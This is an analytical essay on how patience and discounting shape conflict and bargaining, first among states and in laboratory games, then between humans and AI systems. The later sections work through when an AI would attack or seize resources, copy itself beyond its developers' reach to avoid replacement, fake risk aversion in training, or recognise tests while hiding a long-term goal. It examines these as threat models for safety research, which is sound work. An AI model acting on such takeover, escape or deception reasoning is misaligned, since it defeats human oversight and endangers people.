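Rivals may need weapons even if they never fight, because what each side could win in a war affects what it can demand in a settlement. According to McBride and Skaperdas, a 1996 paper by Skaperdas and Syropoulos showed that rivals spend more on arms when the future matters more to them. That paper didn't distinguish between open war and a settlement reached under the threat of war, so it didn't show that patience makes war more likely.

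In McBride and Skaperdas (2009), *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, each side's arms spending rises in proportion to the discounted value of what it could win. If war destroys half of one period's output, winning is worth 9.5 periods of output when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 19.5 when it is 0.95. This small increase in patience therefore more than doubles each side's arms spending.

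Patience also affects how long rivals take to reach a deal. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either could break the deal. He finds that patience makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach.

Patience can make a deal easier to enforce. Suppose two states split a benefit of 1 unit a year equally. A state that cheats gets 1.5 units a year until the other notices, after which both get −0.5 units a year forever. If the states discount the future at 5% a year, the deal holds as long as each would notice cheating within about 14 years. At 1% a year, the limit rises to about 69 years. If the split instead gives one state only 0.1 units a year, the other must notice its cheating sooner, within about 7 years at the 5% rate or 36 years at the 1% rate.

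Bargaining works less well when states are more patient. Suppose the two possible deals split the benefit 70–30 and 30–70, and each state loses 0.5 units a year until one of them gives in. In Fearon's model, if neither concedes at the start, they take an average of 5 years to agree when they discount at 5% a year, and 25 years when they discount at 1%. The more patient states hold out for longer because getting the better deal is worth 40 units to them, compared with 8 for the less patient states, and because conceding today rather than next year matters less to them.

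The patient states expect to wait 25 years, but the delay uses up only a fifth of their discounted future, the same share as at the higher discount rate. Anyone with a shorter horizon who depends on the deal would be much worse off. Fearon's result also assumes that only two deals are possible and that neither state gives in immediately, though a state might if it expected the other to hold out. He suggests that hard bargaining of this kind helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

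### When victory lasts

In 2000, Garfinkel and Skaperdas went beyond the losses from delay and arms spending with a model of open war, in which rivals who know each other's strength fight even though they could settle. McBride and Skaperdas extended the idea to rivalries with no final period. Their explanation requires that the rivals can't make a binding long-term agreement to limit arms, and that winning a war changes the balance of power for a long time.

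For example, suppose two groups share an output of 100 units a period, and each spends 15 on arms. In peace, each gets half the output minus its spending on arms, or 35 units. A war would destroy 60% of one period's output. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner then takes the full 100 units in every later period and needs no arms because its rival is gone.

In the war period, each side can expect 5 units (half of the remaining 40, minus 15 for arms), which is 30 less than in peace. In each later period, each side has an even chance of getting 100 units, so it can expect 50, which is 15 more than in peace. War is therefore better for both sides when 15γ/(1−γ) exceeds 30, or when γ is above 2/3.

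| γ | Value of peace to each side | Value of war to each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 70 | 55 |
| 2/3 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 350 | 455 |
| 0.99 | 3,500 | 4,955 |

Patient rivals fight here because war destroys 60 units once but saves the 30 units they would otherwise spend on arms in every later period. When γ is above 2/3, no side payment could prevent war, because the two sides together get more from war than from armed peace.

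Disarmament would be better than either war or armed peace. If both groups gave up their arms after the first period, each would be 30 units better off than with war, however patient they were. But neither could trust the other to stay disarmed, since a group that secretly rearmed could take everything. Partial disarmament might not be enough for very patient groups. With γ = 0.99, they would have to cut their arms spending from 15 units a period to about 0.3 before peace became better than war.

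The example also assumes that the economy recovers fully after one period. If war permanently reduced output by 30%, the winner would get 70 units a period, and each side's even chance of winning would be worth 35, the same as it gets in peace. Neither side could then expect to gain from war, however patient it was. A patient side's choice therefore depends on whether the damage from war lasts as long as the benefits of winning.

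In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, McBride and Skaperdas argue that this helps to explain long civil wars. After years of fighting, both sides should have learned a good deal about each other's strength, so ignorance of it, which economists often blame for war, seems a weaker explanation. The same logic can apply to nonviolent disputes such as lawsuits. Settling a lawsuit may attract more of them and winning in court may deter them, so the more a company cares about future cases, the more reason it has to go to trial.

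### When one side expects to become weaker

Fighting can also appeal to a side that expects to lose power. A rising side may want to offer its rival a fair and lasting deal, but both sides know it could demand better terms once it is stronger. The declining side therefore can't rely on the promise, and may attack while it still has good odds. This is a commitment problem, which the political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 is a major cause of war.

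Tingley studies a model that Fearon proposed in 1995. Two sides divide a resource worth 1 unit in each period. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side either accepts it or starts a war, which reduces each side's payoff by c. The winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising side's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period.

From the second period on, the rising side offers only just enough to prevent war. The most it can do to keep the peace in the first period is to give its rival the whole resource. The declining side will still choose war if

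γp₂ − p₁ > c(1−γ)².

Suppose p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.7 and c is 0.2. With γ = 0.7, war is worth 2.13 units to the declining side. Peace is worth at most 1.56 units, because even if that side received the whole resource in the first period, it would get only 0.24 in each later period, so it attacks. With γ = 0.3, war is worth only 0.80 units, and the rising side can prevent it by offering 73% of the resource in the first period. For these values of p₁, p₂ and c, the declining side attacks when γ is above 0.5.

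The more patient the declining side is, the smaller the shift in power it will tolerate. If the rising side starts with a 30% chance of winning and c is 0.2, these are the largest increases that leave peace possible:

| γ | Largest increase in the rising side's chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | any increase |
| 0.5 | 40 percentage points |
| 0.7 | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 3.6 points |
| 0.99 | 0.3 points |

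The speed of the shift matters because the rising side has to compensate its rival before the shift happens. If the rising side's power will grow over a year, it can hand over up to a year's worth of the resource first, but if the growth will happen overnight, it can hand over only a day's worth, which is very little compensation for a permanent loss.

These limits look too strict for most real rivals because they depend on the rising side keeping everything that both sides save by avoiding war. Suppose instead that war would permanently destroy 20% of the resource and the two sides would always split this saving equally. Even a perfectly patient declining side would then accept an increase of up to 12.5 percentage points. The declining side therefore has much less to fear from a rising side that it can trust to share some of the benefits of peace.

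### What happened in the laboratory

These models are hard to test on real wars because it is hard to measure how much political leaders care about the future. Tingley therefore tested Fearon's model on students, using the values in the example above. He told 36 of them that each game had a 30% chance of continuing after every period, and another 36 that it had a 70% chance. Each student played a set of games against the 11 others in the session, then repeated the set. They earned a dollar for each point in one of the two sets, chosen at random.

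In the second set, when the students had more experience, those whose game was likely to continue rejected 63% of first-period offers, compared with 51% for the others. This difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), and Tingley found no significant difference when he combined both sets. The difference was much clearer for generous offers of at least 70% of the resource. In the second set, students rejected 61% of these when the game was likely to continue and 35% when it wasn't (p < 0.01).

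The effect should be easiest to see in responses to generous offers, because the model predicts that players in both groups will reject low ones. But students chose what to offer, so this comparison is less controlled than one between groups that received identical offers. The students also didn't follow the model closely. It predicts that the group with the longer shadow of the future would reject every first offer, but that group accepted more than a third of the generous ones.

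Learning seems to have made the students more inclined towards war. In the first set, the two groups rejected almost the same share of offers overall. Tingley also ran the 70% version with students on a game theory course, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer of average size, although the margin of error included zero.

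McBride and Skaperdas ran a simpler test with 72 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, which they describe in a draft of an article published in 2014. Two players competed for 100 points a round. Each chose once, at the start, whether to split the points or to "flip", which meant fighting for them. If both chose to split, each got 20 points a round after spending 30 on arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

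They varied the chance that the game would continue after each round:

| Chance of continuing | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

Subjects chose to fight far more often when the game could continue than when it had to end after one round. But they fought about as often when the chance of another round was 0.5 as when it was 0.75. In two of the three sessions they fought slightly more at 0.5, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. McBride and Skaperdas point out that anyone maximising expected points would fight in both cases. The experiment shows that people switch to fighting once the future is long enough for fighting to earn more points, but not that they become steadily more aggressive as it gets longer.

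Individual choices varied a lot. For 40 of the 72 subjects, fighting became more common at least once as the chance of continuing rose, and never became less common. Five subjects never chose to fight, and three always did.

Other experiments have found that a longer shadow of the future increases cooperation. Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same three chances of continuing. Tingley reports that Dal Bó compared games with an uncertain end to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. Cooperation increased because the game might continue, not simply because there were more rounds to play. Earlier experiments were more mixed. For example, Palfrey and Rosenthal found in 1994 that repetition only slightly changed how much people contributed to a shared good.

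These findings don't contradict the two conflict experiments, because players in the prisoner's dilemma can't eliminate each other. A longer game there gives a victim more time to punish a cheat. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a loser can't do anything, and a longer game gives the winner more time to enjoy the prize. How people respond to a long future seems to depend on the consequences of hostile acts, not on a general tendency to become friendlier or more aggressive.

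All of these experiments changed how likely the game was to continue, not how much players cared about later rewards. The two are mathematically equivalent, but people may respond to them differently. The conflict experiments also gave players no way to build trust, or to punish an opponent without fighting over everything at stake. Real rivals usually have such options, and it's less clear how patience would affect a choice among all of them.

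### Would humans and AIs be this kind of rival?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this research to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity, have conflicting goals and can plan strategically. He starts from the fact that war destroys resources the two sides could have shared. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 40% from fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 40%.

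He argues that humans and AIs could still fail to agree on a split, partly because they might disagree about who would win. If both sides in the example thought they had a 70% chance, each would demand 56%, which adds up to more than there is. He argues that such disagreements are likely because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and nobody has ever seen a war between humans and AIs. He also expects people to overestimate their chances. Greater patience wouldn't correct that mistake, and it could make a war for lasting control look even more attractive to a side that overestimates its chances.

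Goldstein's other main concern is that AIs could quickly become more powerful. More computing power and data tend to make AI systems more capable, and new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. AI systems may also speed up the development of better AI. Humanity would then be losing power relative to AIs, which would give it a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first.

In the model that Tingley tested, the declining side's patience determines whether war breaks out. If AI is gaining power, humans are the declining side, so their patience matters most. A government that cares about the next thousand years has more reason to shut down a growing AI than one that cares about the next election. Tingley quotes the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who observe that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons and so have less reason to fight now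 over future threats. Short horizons could make these leaders less likely to attack AI preventively, but could also lead them to ignore a real danger.

A patient AI that expects to grow stronger has less reason to attack. It can concede a lot now and expect better terms later. A patient AI is more dangerous if it is losing power, perhaps because its developers plan to replace it or are getting better at controlling it. Its patience then gives it more reason to act while it still can.

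Some things that humans and AIs might bargain over would change the balance of power between them. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and an AI that people allowed to improve itself a little would be a little stronger. Goldstein considers such disputes unusually hard to settle by compromise, because even a partial concession makes it easier for the other side to demand more.

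Goldstein also questions whether threats of retaliation, which support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, would work between opponents as different as humans and AIs. "Tit for tat" means doing to others what they have just done to you, but AIs may have no equivalent of civilians, cities or farmland. If they have none, people couldn't offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of human ones. He concludes that a war between humans and AIs might be especially hard to limit.

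One of his examples shows how restraint depends on trust. If both sides keep a war limited, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and its opponent gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies can often rely on boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, but humans and AIs would have to invent most of theirs.

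### Could legal rights make a settlement last?

Goldstein proposes that governments give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to lose from a war. This is the policy he defends with Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, or even giving them a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. These proposals try to make peace more valuable to AIs whatever their goals are. (They would cost humanity much less if an AI's wants were limited.)

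The main objection follows from Goldstein's own account of shifting power. A legal right protects its holder only as long as someone can enforce it. AIs could ignore human property rights if they became much stronger than humanity, and if humans stayed in control, a later government could repeal the AIs' rights. An agreement that both sides wanted today might fail because neither believed the other would keep it.

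More trade can help, but only if it creates enough value. Suppose that, without trade, humans and AIs compete for 1 unit a period. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance after the AIs grow stronger. Ignoring the costs of war, very patient humans won't accept less than 0.7 units a period in the long run, because they could expect that much by fighting now. Once the AIs are stronger, they can also expect 0.7 units a period from fighting. A total of 1 unit isn't enough to satisfy both, but trade would solve this problem if it raised the total to more than 1.4 units.

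If the total is 2 units a period, humans could get 0.7 and the AIs 1.3. An AI that broke the agreement might seize all 2 units for one period, but it would then have to fight without the benefits of trade and could expect only 0.7 units a period. Compared with keeping the agreement, it would gain 0.7 units immediately and lose 0.6 in each later period. Keeping the agreement is better if the AI's γ is above about 0.54, so patience favours peace here, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

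This works only if humans would really stop trading after the AI broke its promise. A powerful AI might cut their share from 0.7 to 0.4, and they would be better off accepting that than fighting a war worth 0.3 to them. Knowing this in advance, they might prefer to fight while they were stronger. They would have more reason to trust the agreement if courts that AIs depend on, or other AIs that want their own property to be safe, would also punish the AI for breaking it.

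The argument for rights also works only while humans contribute something that AIs can't easily replace. If an AI could run every factory and laboratory by itself, trade with people would add little to what it could produce alone, and patience would no longer give it a reason to keep its promises. The argument is therefore weakest for AIs that could soon do without human labour, infrastructure or cooperation.

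Slower progress would give an agreement a better chance. Goldstein recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities can grow, including by restricting AI systems that improve other AI systems. These limits would directly reduce the shift in power and leave more time to compensate whichever side was losing ground. But the limits are themselves an agreement that someone could break. In Fearon's model, cooperation depends on how quickly each side would notice cheating. An AI that improved itself in secret might already be too strong to punish by the time anyone found out.

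Goldstein's analysis doesn't apply to an AI far stronger than humanity, since such an AI would lose very little by fighting and have no need to bargain. People and AIs would have to reach a settlement before AIs became that strong, and the settlement would have to last after they did. Patience could make them slow to agree, because each side would hold out for better terms. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they expect the benefits of cooperation to last only a limited time, so people and AIs might bargain faster if they knew they would soon lose the chance to make a deal.

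## Which goals would leave a patient AI content with less?

A patient AI could be content with a small share of the world's resources if that share met its goal almost fully and the AI could count on keeping it. How much each additional unit of resources adds within a year depends on the AI's goal, not on its patience. The case for large-scale seizure of resources depends on both a long future and a goal that keeps benefiting from more resources.

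Take again the AI with a 50% chance of winning a fight for control and a 90% chance of lasting coexistence. One-off losses aside, it refrains if coexistence gives it more than about 56% of the value of having everything. But 56% of the value doesn't always take 56% of the resources:

| Value per year from a share x of all resources | Share needed to make coexistence better |
| --- | --- |
| x | 56% |
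| square root of x | 31% |
| tenth root of x | 0.3% |
| rises with x up to a millionth, then stays flat | 0.00006% |

Greater patience doesn't change these shares. The AI in the last row has a satiable goal, one that a limited amount of resources can meet almost fully. The AIs in the second and third rows always want more, but they value each additional unit less than the one before. This makes them risk-averse in resources, so they prefer a sure modest amount to a gamble on a large one.

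### What an AI would give up by attacking

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win than a very powerful one, and has less motive to try. Its motive depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get from successful and failed aggression.

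Shulman suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AIs, developers might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what cooperation and successful aggression are worth to an AI. But what they give the AI has to depend on its good behaviour. Suppose success is worth 100 units to an AI and cooperation 95. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it needs a better than 95% chance of success for attacking to be the better choice. If it would keep 90 units after failing, it needs only a better than 50% chance.

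### A small wage instead of half the universe

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, develops this idea into a proposal for AI companies. It starts with an AI that values every unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over. To keep that AI from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Even if they were willing to give that much, the AI might not believe them, and if it did receive that share, it would be well placed to seize the rest.

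Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, ideally with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects, and α sets how quickly further dollars lose their value. With α = 0.01, the first $100 takes the AI 63% of the way to its maximum utility, and $394 takes it 98% of the way, so gaining the rest of the universe could add only the remaining 2%.

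This AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. If P is the chance that people pay and Q is the chance that rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed (1/α) ln(P/(P−Q)). With a 90% chance of payment and a 50% chance of successful rebellion, $82 is enough. If rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, the formula doesn't apply, because no payment would outweigh a large enough prize.

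With this kind of goal, a more patient AI is cheaper to satisfy. Forethought translates $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day, assuming that the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. At 1% a year, about one cent a day would be enough, because the AI gives more weight to later payments and they all count towards the same limited total. Patience also reduces the extra cost of paying late. If people could pay only after five years, the offer would have to rise to $633 at the 10% rate, but only to about $413 at 1%.

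Developers wouldn't have to hit an exact level of risk aversion. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day at the 10% rate, which could still be a bargain for a very capable AI. But an AI can also be too risk-averse. With α = 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394, because $10 already gives it nearly everything it wants.

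An AI with α = 0.01 that was certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. But Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be more confident of winning than of getting paid. It hopes people could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal any bad goals and help make their successors safe.

Otherwise, risk aversion might only delay an attempt until it was almost certain to succeed. Risk-neutral AIs would probably try earlier, and a failed attempt could alert people to the danger. But some of those early attempts might succeed.

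### Could developers train an AI to be risk-averse?

The simplest methods Forethought proposes use existing techniques. Developers could describe risk aversion in the documents that set out how an AI should behave, or train the AI to give cautious answers to hypothetical questions. They could also offer it real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and reward the choice that fits the target function. The AI would receive its winnings and spend them as it liked, subject to safety checks.

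A more ambitious method pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning. The payments grow as rewards accumulate, so that each reward adds the same amount of utility under the target utility function. If α is 0.01 and each reward is worth a tenth of the maximum utility, the first reward pays $10.54, the fifth $18.23 and the ninth $69.31.

Now suppose the AI can have five rewards for certain or an even chance of nine or none. The five rewards pay $69 in total, while the gamble pays $115 on average. Training favours the certain five because the gamble yields only 4.5 rewards on average, so the AI learns to pass up the larger average payment. The method can't teach this when only two results are possible, such as passing or failing a task, because any AI that wants money will try to pass.

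Risk aversion has some advantages as a training target. Developers can calculate which gamble an AI should choose, but they may struggle to tell whether it followed instructions when it wrote millions of lines of code. A risk-averse AI could also be safe to employ even if it ended up with the wrong goal, such as getting paperclips, as long as it was cautious enough in pursuing it.

The biggest doubt is whether an AI that is cautious about small sums would also be cautious when it had a chance to take over the world. Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to do that, so Forethought suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. It also cites early experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which language models trained on low stakes stayed substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse when the stakes were astronomically high. These results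 are encouraging, but a model may behave differently when it has a real chance to escape than when it chooses between described gambles.

A patient AI with a hidden, ambitious goal would also have good reason to fake risk aversion during training. Forethought hopes that AIs would learn risk aversion before they could fake it. It cites work by Betley and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-4o chose cautiously between gambles, and described itself as cautious, after a single pass over 32 training examples. That suggests AIs can learn the behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show that they would keep it while learning to pursue long-term goals.

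### Caution about disasters

Risk aversion can give an AI a new motive to take control, because the AI would care enormously about avoiding terrible outcomes. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

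For other goals, the paper's answer is that softening a disaster can be nearly as good as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which a successful rebellion would prevent. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperation leaves the risk at 20%, but gives the AI a 51% chance of a payment it can use to soften the disaster. The chance of a disaster that the AI can't soften is then 9.8%, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate if the payment is at least $394.

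This works only if a small payment would help in the disaster the AI fears. If the AI believed that a rival would take everything unless the AI did so first, $394 would be no use to it. Its attitude to resources would depend on how much they improved its chance of winning.

### Can an AI bank what it has gained?

An AI banks a gain by turning it into something that nobody can take away later. If its goal is to have made paperclips, it banks each one by making it, even if someone later melts it down. Making paperclips now isn't enough if the goal is for them to exist in a thousand years, because they could be destroyed before then. Money in an account that the AI's developers control isn't banked either, because they can take it back.

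Banking can remove much of the pressure that a constant risk of shutdown puts on a patient AI. Suppose people pay the AI with α = 0.01 $10 a day, and it immediately spends the money on paperclips that count forever. If the yearly risk of shutdown is 1%, the AI has about a 0.1% chance of being shut down before it has earned $394. People will almost certainly shut it down eventually, but by then it will have little left to gain, so its goal makes it act as though it were short-sighted, even if it weighs every year equally.

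An AI that can only save has more reason to escape. Suppose it has $1,000 and cares only about still having the money in 1,000 years. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone will confiscate the money, the AI has a 37% chance of keeping it that long. An escape with a 50% chance of making the money permanently safe would be a better bet, even if failure would cost the AI everything.

But banking also leaves an AI with less to lose. Suppose an AI gets 99 units of value a year from a satiable goal and would get one more from controlling everything. If it would lose the 99 units in a failed attack, it needs a better than 99% chance of success. If it has already secured those units for good, an attack with a 50% chance gains it half a unit a year on average and puts none of them at risk. That gain is worth 50 units when γ = 0.99 but 500,000 when γ = 0.999999, enough that it could outweigh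 a large one-off loss from attacking.

Forethought's utility function partly avoids this problem, because wealth that an AI would keep in any case doesn't change how it chooses between gambles. However rich it already is, the AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of another $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, so continued wages still give it a reason to cooperate. But once it has banked $1,000, everything else it could ever acquire would add less than 0.005% of its maximum utility. Any other motive, even a weak one, could then determine what it did.

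### Does a long horizon undo satiation?

Some needs recur every year, and a long future multiplies them. An AI that uses up one unit of resources a year needs a billion units to keep going for a billion years. If it discounts the future, it can meet nearly all of its goal with a smaller stock:

| γ per year | Stock needed to secure 99% of the value |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 44 units |
| 0.99 | 459 units |
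| 0.999999 | 4.6 million units |
| 1, for a billion years | 990 million units |

A need can grow a billionfold and still be small. If a unit is one tonne of matter, a billion units are less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. The AI may not need a stockpile if it has a renewable source, such as land that collects enough sunlight to supply one unit a year.

If an AI's satisfaction depends on what it spends each year, a more patient AI doesn't need a higher salary, but it cares much more about whether the salary will continue for thousands of years. Suppose $394 a year brings it to 98% of its maximum satisfaction. Paying that salary costs people just over a dollar a day, however patient the AI is. If the AI discounts by 10% a year, an endless salary of $394 is worth about $3,940 to it today. With a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.999999, the same salary is worth $394 million.

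Survival can be a much more demanding goal. An AI that lowers its yearly risk of destruction from one in a million to one in a billion raises its expected life from a million years to a billion. Suppose it values only being alive, and could achieve this reduction by taking control, but a failed attempt would destroy it. Patience then makes a huge difference to the gamble it would accept:

| γ per year | Value at one-in-a-million risk | Value at one-in-a-billion risk | Chance of success needed |
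| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 99.99 years | 100 years | 99.99% |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 years | 999,000 years | 50% |
| 1 | 1 million years | 1 billion years | 0.1% |

The AI in the last row would risk immediate destruction for a 1% chance of greater safety, although it only wants to stay alive. A deadline would make the same goal satiable. If the AI wanted only to be alive in 1,000 years, it would already have a 99.9% chance of success, and perfect safety could add just 0.1 percentage points.

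If an AI wants to survive, how many resources it seeks depends on how well they protect it. If doubling its resources halves its yearly risk of destruction, its expected life doubles. With no discounting, it values resources the same way as an AI that wants endless paperclips. If each doubling cuts the risk by only a tenth, an AI with 1% of all resources can expect to live about half as long as one with everything, so it has much less to gain from a fight.

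An AI might need few resources to protect itself from humans. One contributor to the forum discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion by using well under a trillionth of its resources. The same contributor thinks a weaker AI might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win a conflict. If these guesses are right, an AI that wants only to survive is most dangerous to people before it becomes strong enough to protect itself in other ways. Protection from other AIs or distant civilisations could take far more resources, and a very patient AI would have reason to use them.

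### When is a guarantee as good as ownership?

An AI with modest needs doesn't have to own the resources that meet them. Suppose people guarantee it one unit of resources a year, with a one-in-10,000 chance each year that the guarantee permanently fails. The AI could instead try to seize its own source, with a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it succeeds, it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing the source.

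With γ = 0.99, the guarantee is worth 99 units and the attempt about 50, so the AI accepts the guarantee. With no discounting, the guarantee is worth 10,000 units and the attempt 500,000, so the AI makes the attempt. It would accept the guarantee only if the guarantee's yearly chance of failing were below one in 500,000.

No human institution has lasted long enough to demonstrate that kind of reliability, and a promise between rivals may fail once one of them is strong enough to ignore it. Several independent guarantors could be more reliable than one. If three guarantors each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the others can always replace one that fails, all three will fail in the same year only about once in a million years. But a war or a change of government could bring down all three together, so joint failure would probably be much more frequent than that.

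The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect, because the AI could also lose a source it had seized. If the seized source would carry the same one-in-10,000 yearly risk of loss, the guarantee would be twice as good as the attempt, even for an AI that doesn't discount the future. An AI surrounded by powerful rivals might therefore prefer a share in a well-defended peace to resources it had to defend alone.

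People could also hand over the resources in advance, so that the AI wouldn't have to trust a promise of future supplies. It would still have to trust people not to take the resources back, and it could use the resources to prepare an attack. A source that yields one unit a year would help much less with an attack than a stockpile of a billion units, and would meet the same need for as long as it lasted.

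## Would advanced AI systems be patient, and what do current ones show?

Nobody knows how patient advanced AI systems would be. Long tasks give developers a reason to train for patience, but training doesn't reward anything that happens after a task ends, and developers may soon replace the system. Current language models often look more patient than people when they choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, though changing the wording or order of the options can reverse many of their choices.

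### Why an AI might be patient

A system that needs 1,000 steps to finish a project gets its main reward at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, that reward is worth 0.004% of its full value at the start, so it would barely influence what the system learned to do in its first steps. Developers who want an AI to carry out long projects therefore have a reason to set γ very close to 1, or not to discount at all.

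Patience might also come with general competence. Working out what will happen in ten years takes much the same skills as working out what will happen next week. Some people argue that nobody knows how to build a system that thinks well about distant effects without also caring about them. The usual reply is that an AI could understand the distant future perfectly and still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. That shows a capable, impatient AI is possible, but not that training would produce one.

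An AI doesn't age. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suggest that people probably discount the future because our ancestors evolved in an unpredictable world, where anyone who waited might die first. An AI has no such ancestry, though it learns from text that people wrote. Even if most AIs were impatient, patient ones that could own and invest resources might gradually gain a larger share, as in Christiano's model.

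A more capable AI could also behave more patiently because it forecasts better, without caring more about the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models agents that care equally about every date but forecast distant rewards less accurately. When a forecast is unreliable, such an agent sensibly relies more on the usual value of similar rewards, so it responds less to the particular reward on offer.

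If the usual value is zero and the variance of the forecasting errors grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent acts on average as though it weighted each reward by 1/(1+αt), where α is the error variance for a delay of one period divided by the variance of the rewards. With α = 0.1, a reward ten periods away gets 50% weight. If better forecasting cut α to 0.01, the same reward would get 91% weight. An observer might then think the agent valued the future more, even though only its forecasts had improved.

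### Why it might not be

An agent that learned to care only about its reward in training would be patient until the task ended and indifferent to everything afterwards. It might wait three weeks for a result, but it would have no use for a power station that started running after the task ended. Many jobs people give AI, such as fixing a bug in a program, have an obvious end.

But training may not reliably produce such a limited goal. Suppose one system's goal is to do well on the present task and another's is to do well forever. If their actions in training have no later effects, the two systems will behave identically, and training will not favour either goal. It would favour the first only if the second sometimes gave up reward for a later gain. Developers could test for this by offering such a choice, but a system with a hidden long-term goal might recognise the test and choose the immediate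 reward.

The risk of replacement is another reason for doubt, and Growiec and Prettner's model of people helps show how much it matters. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability M, and otherwise each person dies with probability m. A selfish person weights each further period by (1−M)(1−m). If the population size is constant, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves weights it by 1−M, because children replace those who die. A higher extinction risk makes both kinds of people more impatient, because extinction kills descendants too.

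For an AI, replacement by its developers is like an individual death, and a successor with the same goal is like a child. Suppose developers have a 5% chance of replacing the AI each year, and there is a 1% yearly chance that something ends its whole line. With no pure time preference, its effective horizon depends on what replacement does to its goal:

| What happens to the goal at replacement | Combined yearly factor | Effective horizon |
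| --- | --- | --- |
| It is lost | 0.94 | 17 years |
| It has an even chance of surviving | 0.965 | 29 years |
| It always survives | 0.99 | 100 years |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens people's incentive to prevent it, unless people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. That is a large exception, since lowering the risk is the purpose of such measures. Their argument is more convincing for slow projects. If a defence takes 20 years to build, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving to use it when the yearly risk is 1%, but only 12% when the yearly risk is 10%.

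The same distinction applies to an AI. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, it would have little interest in spending 20 years building an industrial base. But it could have a strong interest in immediately copying itself out of their reach, because that would remove the reason for its impatience.

### Could an AI distrust its later self?

An AI might not be consistently patient. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that weights a payment t days away by 1/(1+t), the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday.

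| Day | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 8 | 10 | wait |
| Tuesday | 16 | 15 | take the 16 |

The agent changes its preference although it has learned nothing new. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would never do this. It would prefer to wait on both days if γ were above about 0.53, and to take the 16 on both days if γ were lower.

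*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that a constant γ is the only rule based purely on delay that always avoids such reversals. It also gives an example of an inconsistent agent that does very badly. The agent cares only about the present step and the next one, and can collect a prize that grows a little with every step it waits. At each step it plans to collect the prize at the next one, so it never collects anything. An AI like this might always intend to seize power but put off the attempt forever. However, slight departures from a constant γ lead to only slight losses.

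Suppose the AI gets the 16 units by breaking a deal with people and the 30 by keeping it. On Monday it can sincerely promise to keep the deal, but on Tuesday it will break it. If it foresees this on Monday, it would give up as much as 2 units that day to stop itself from breaking the deal, and it might ask people to hold the payment until Wednesday. An AI that distrusted its later self could therefore welcome outside enforcement.

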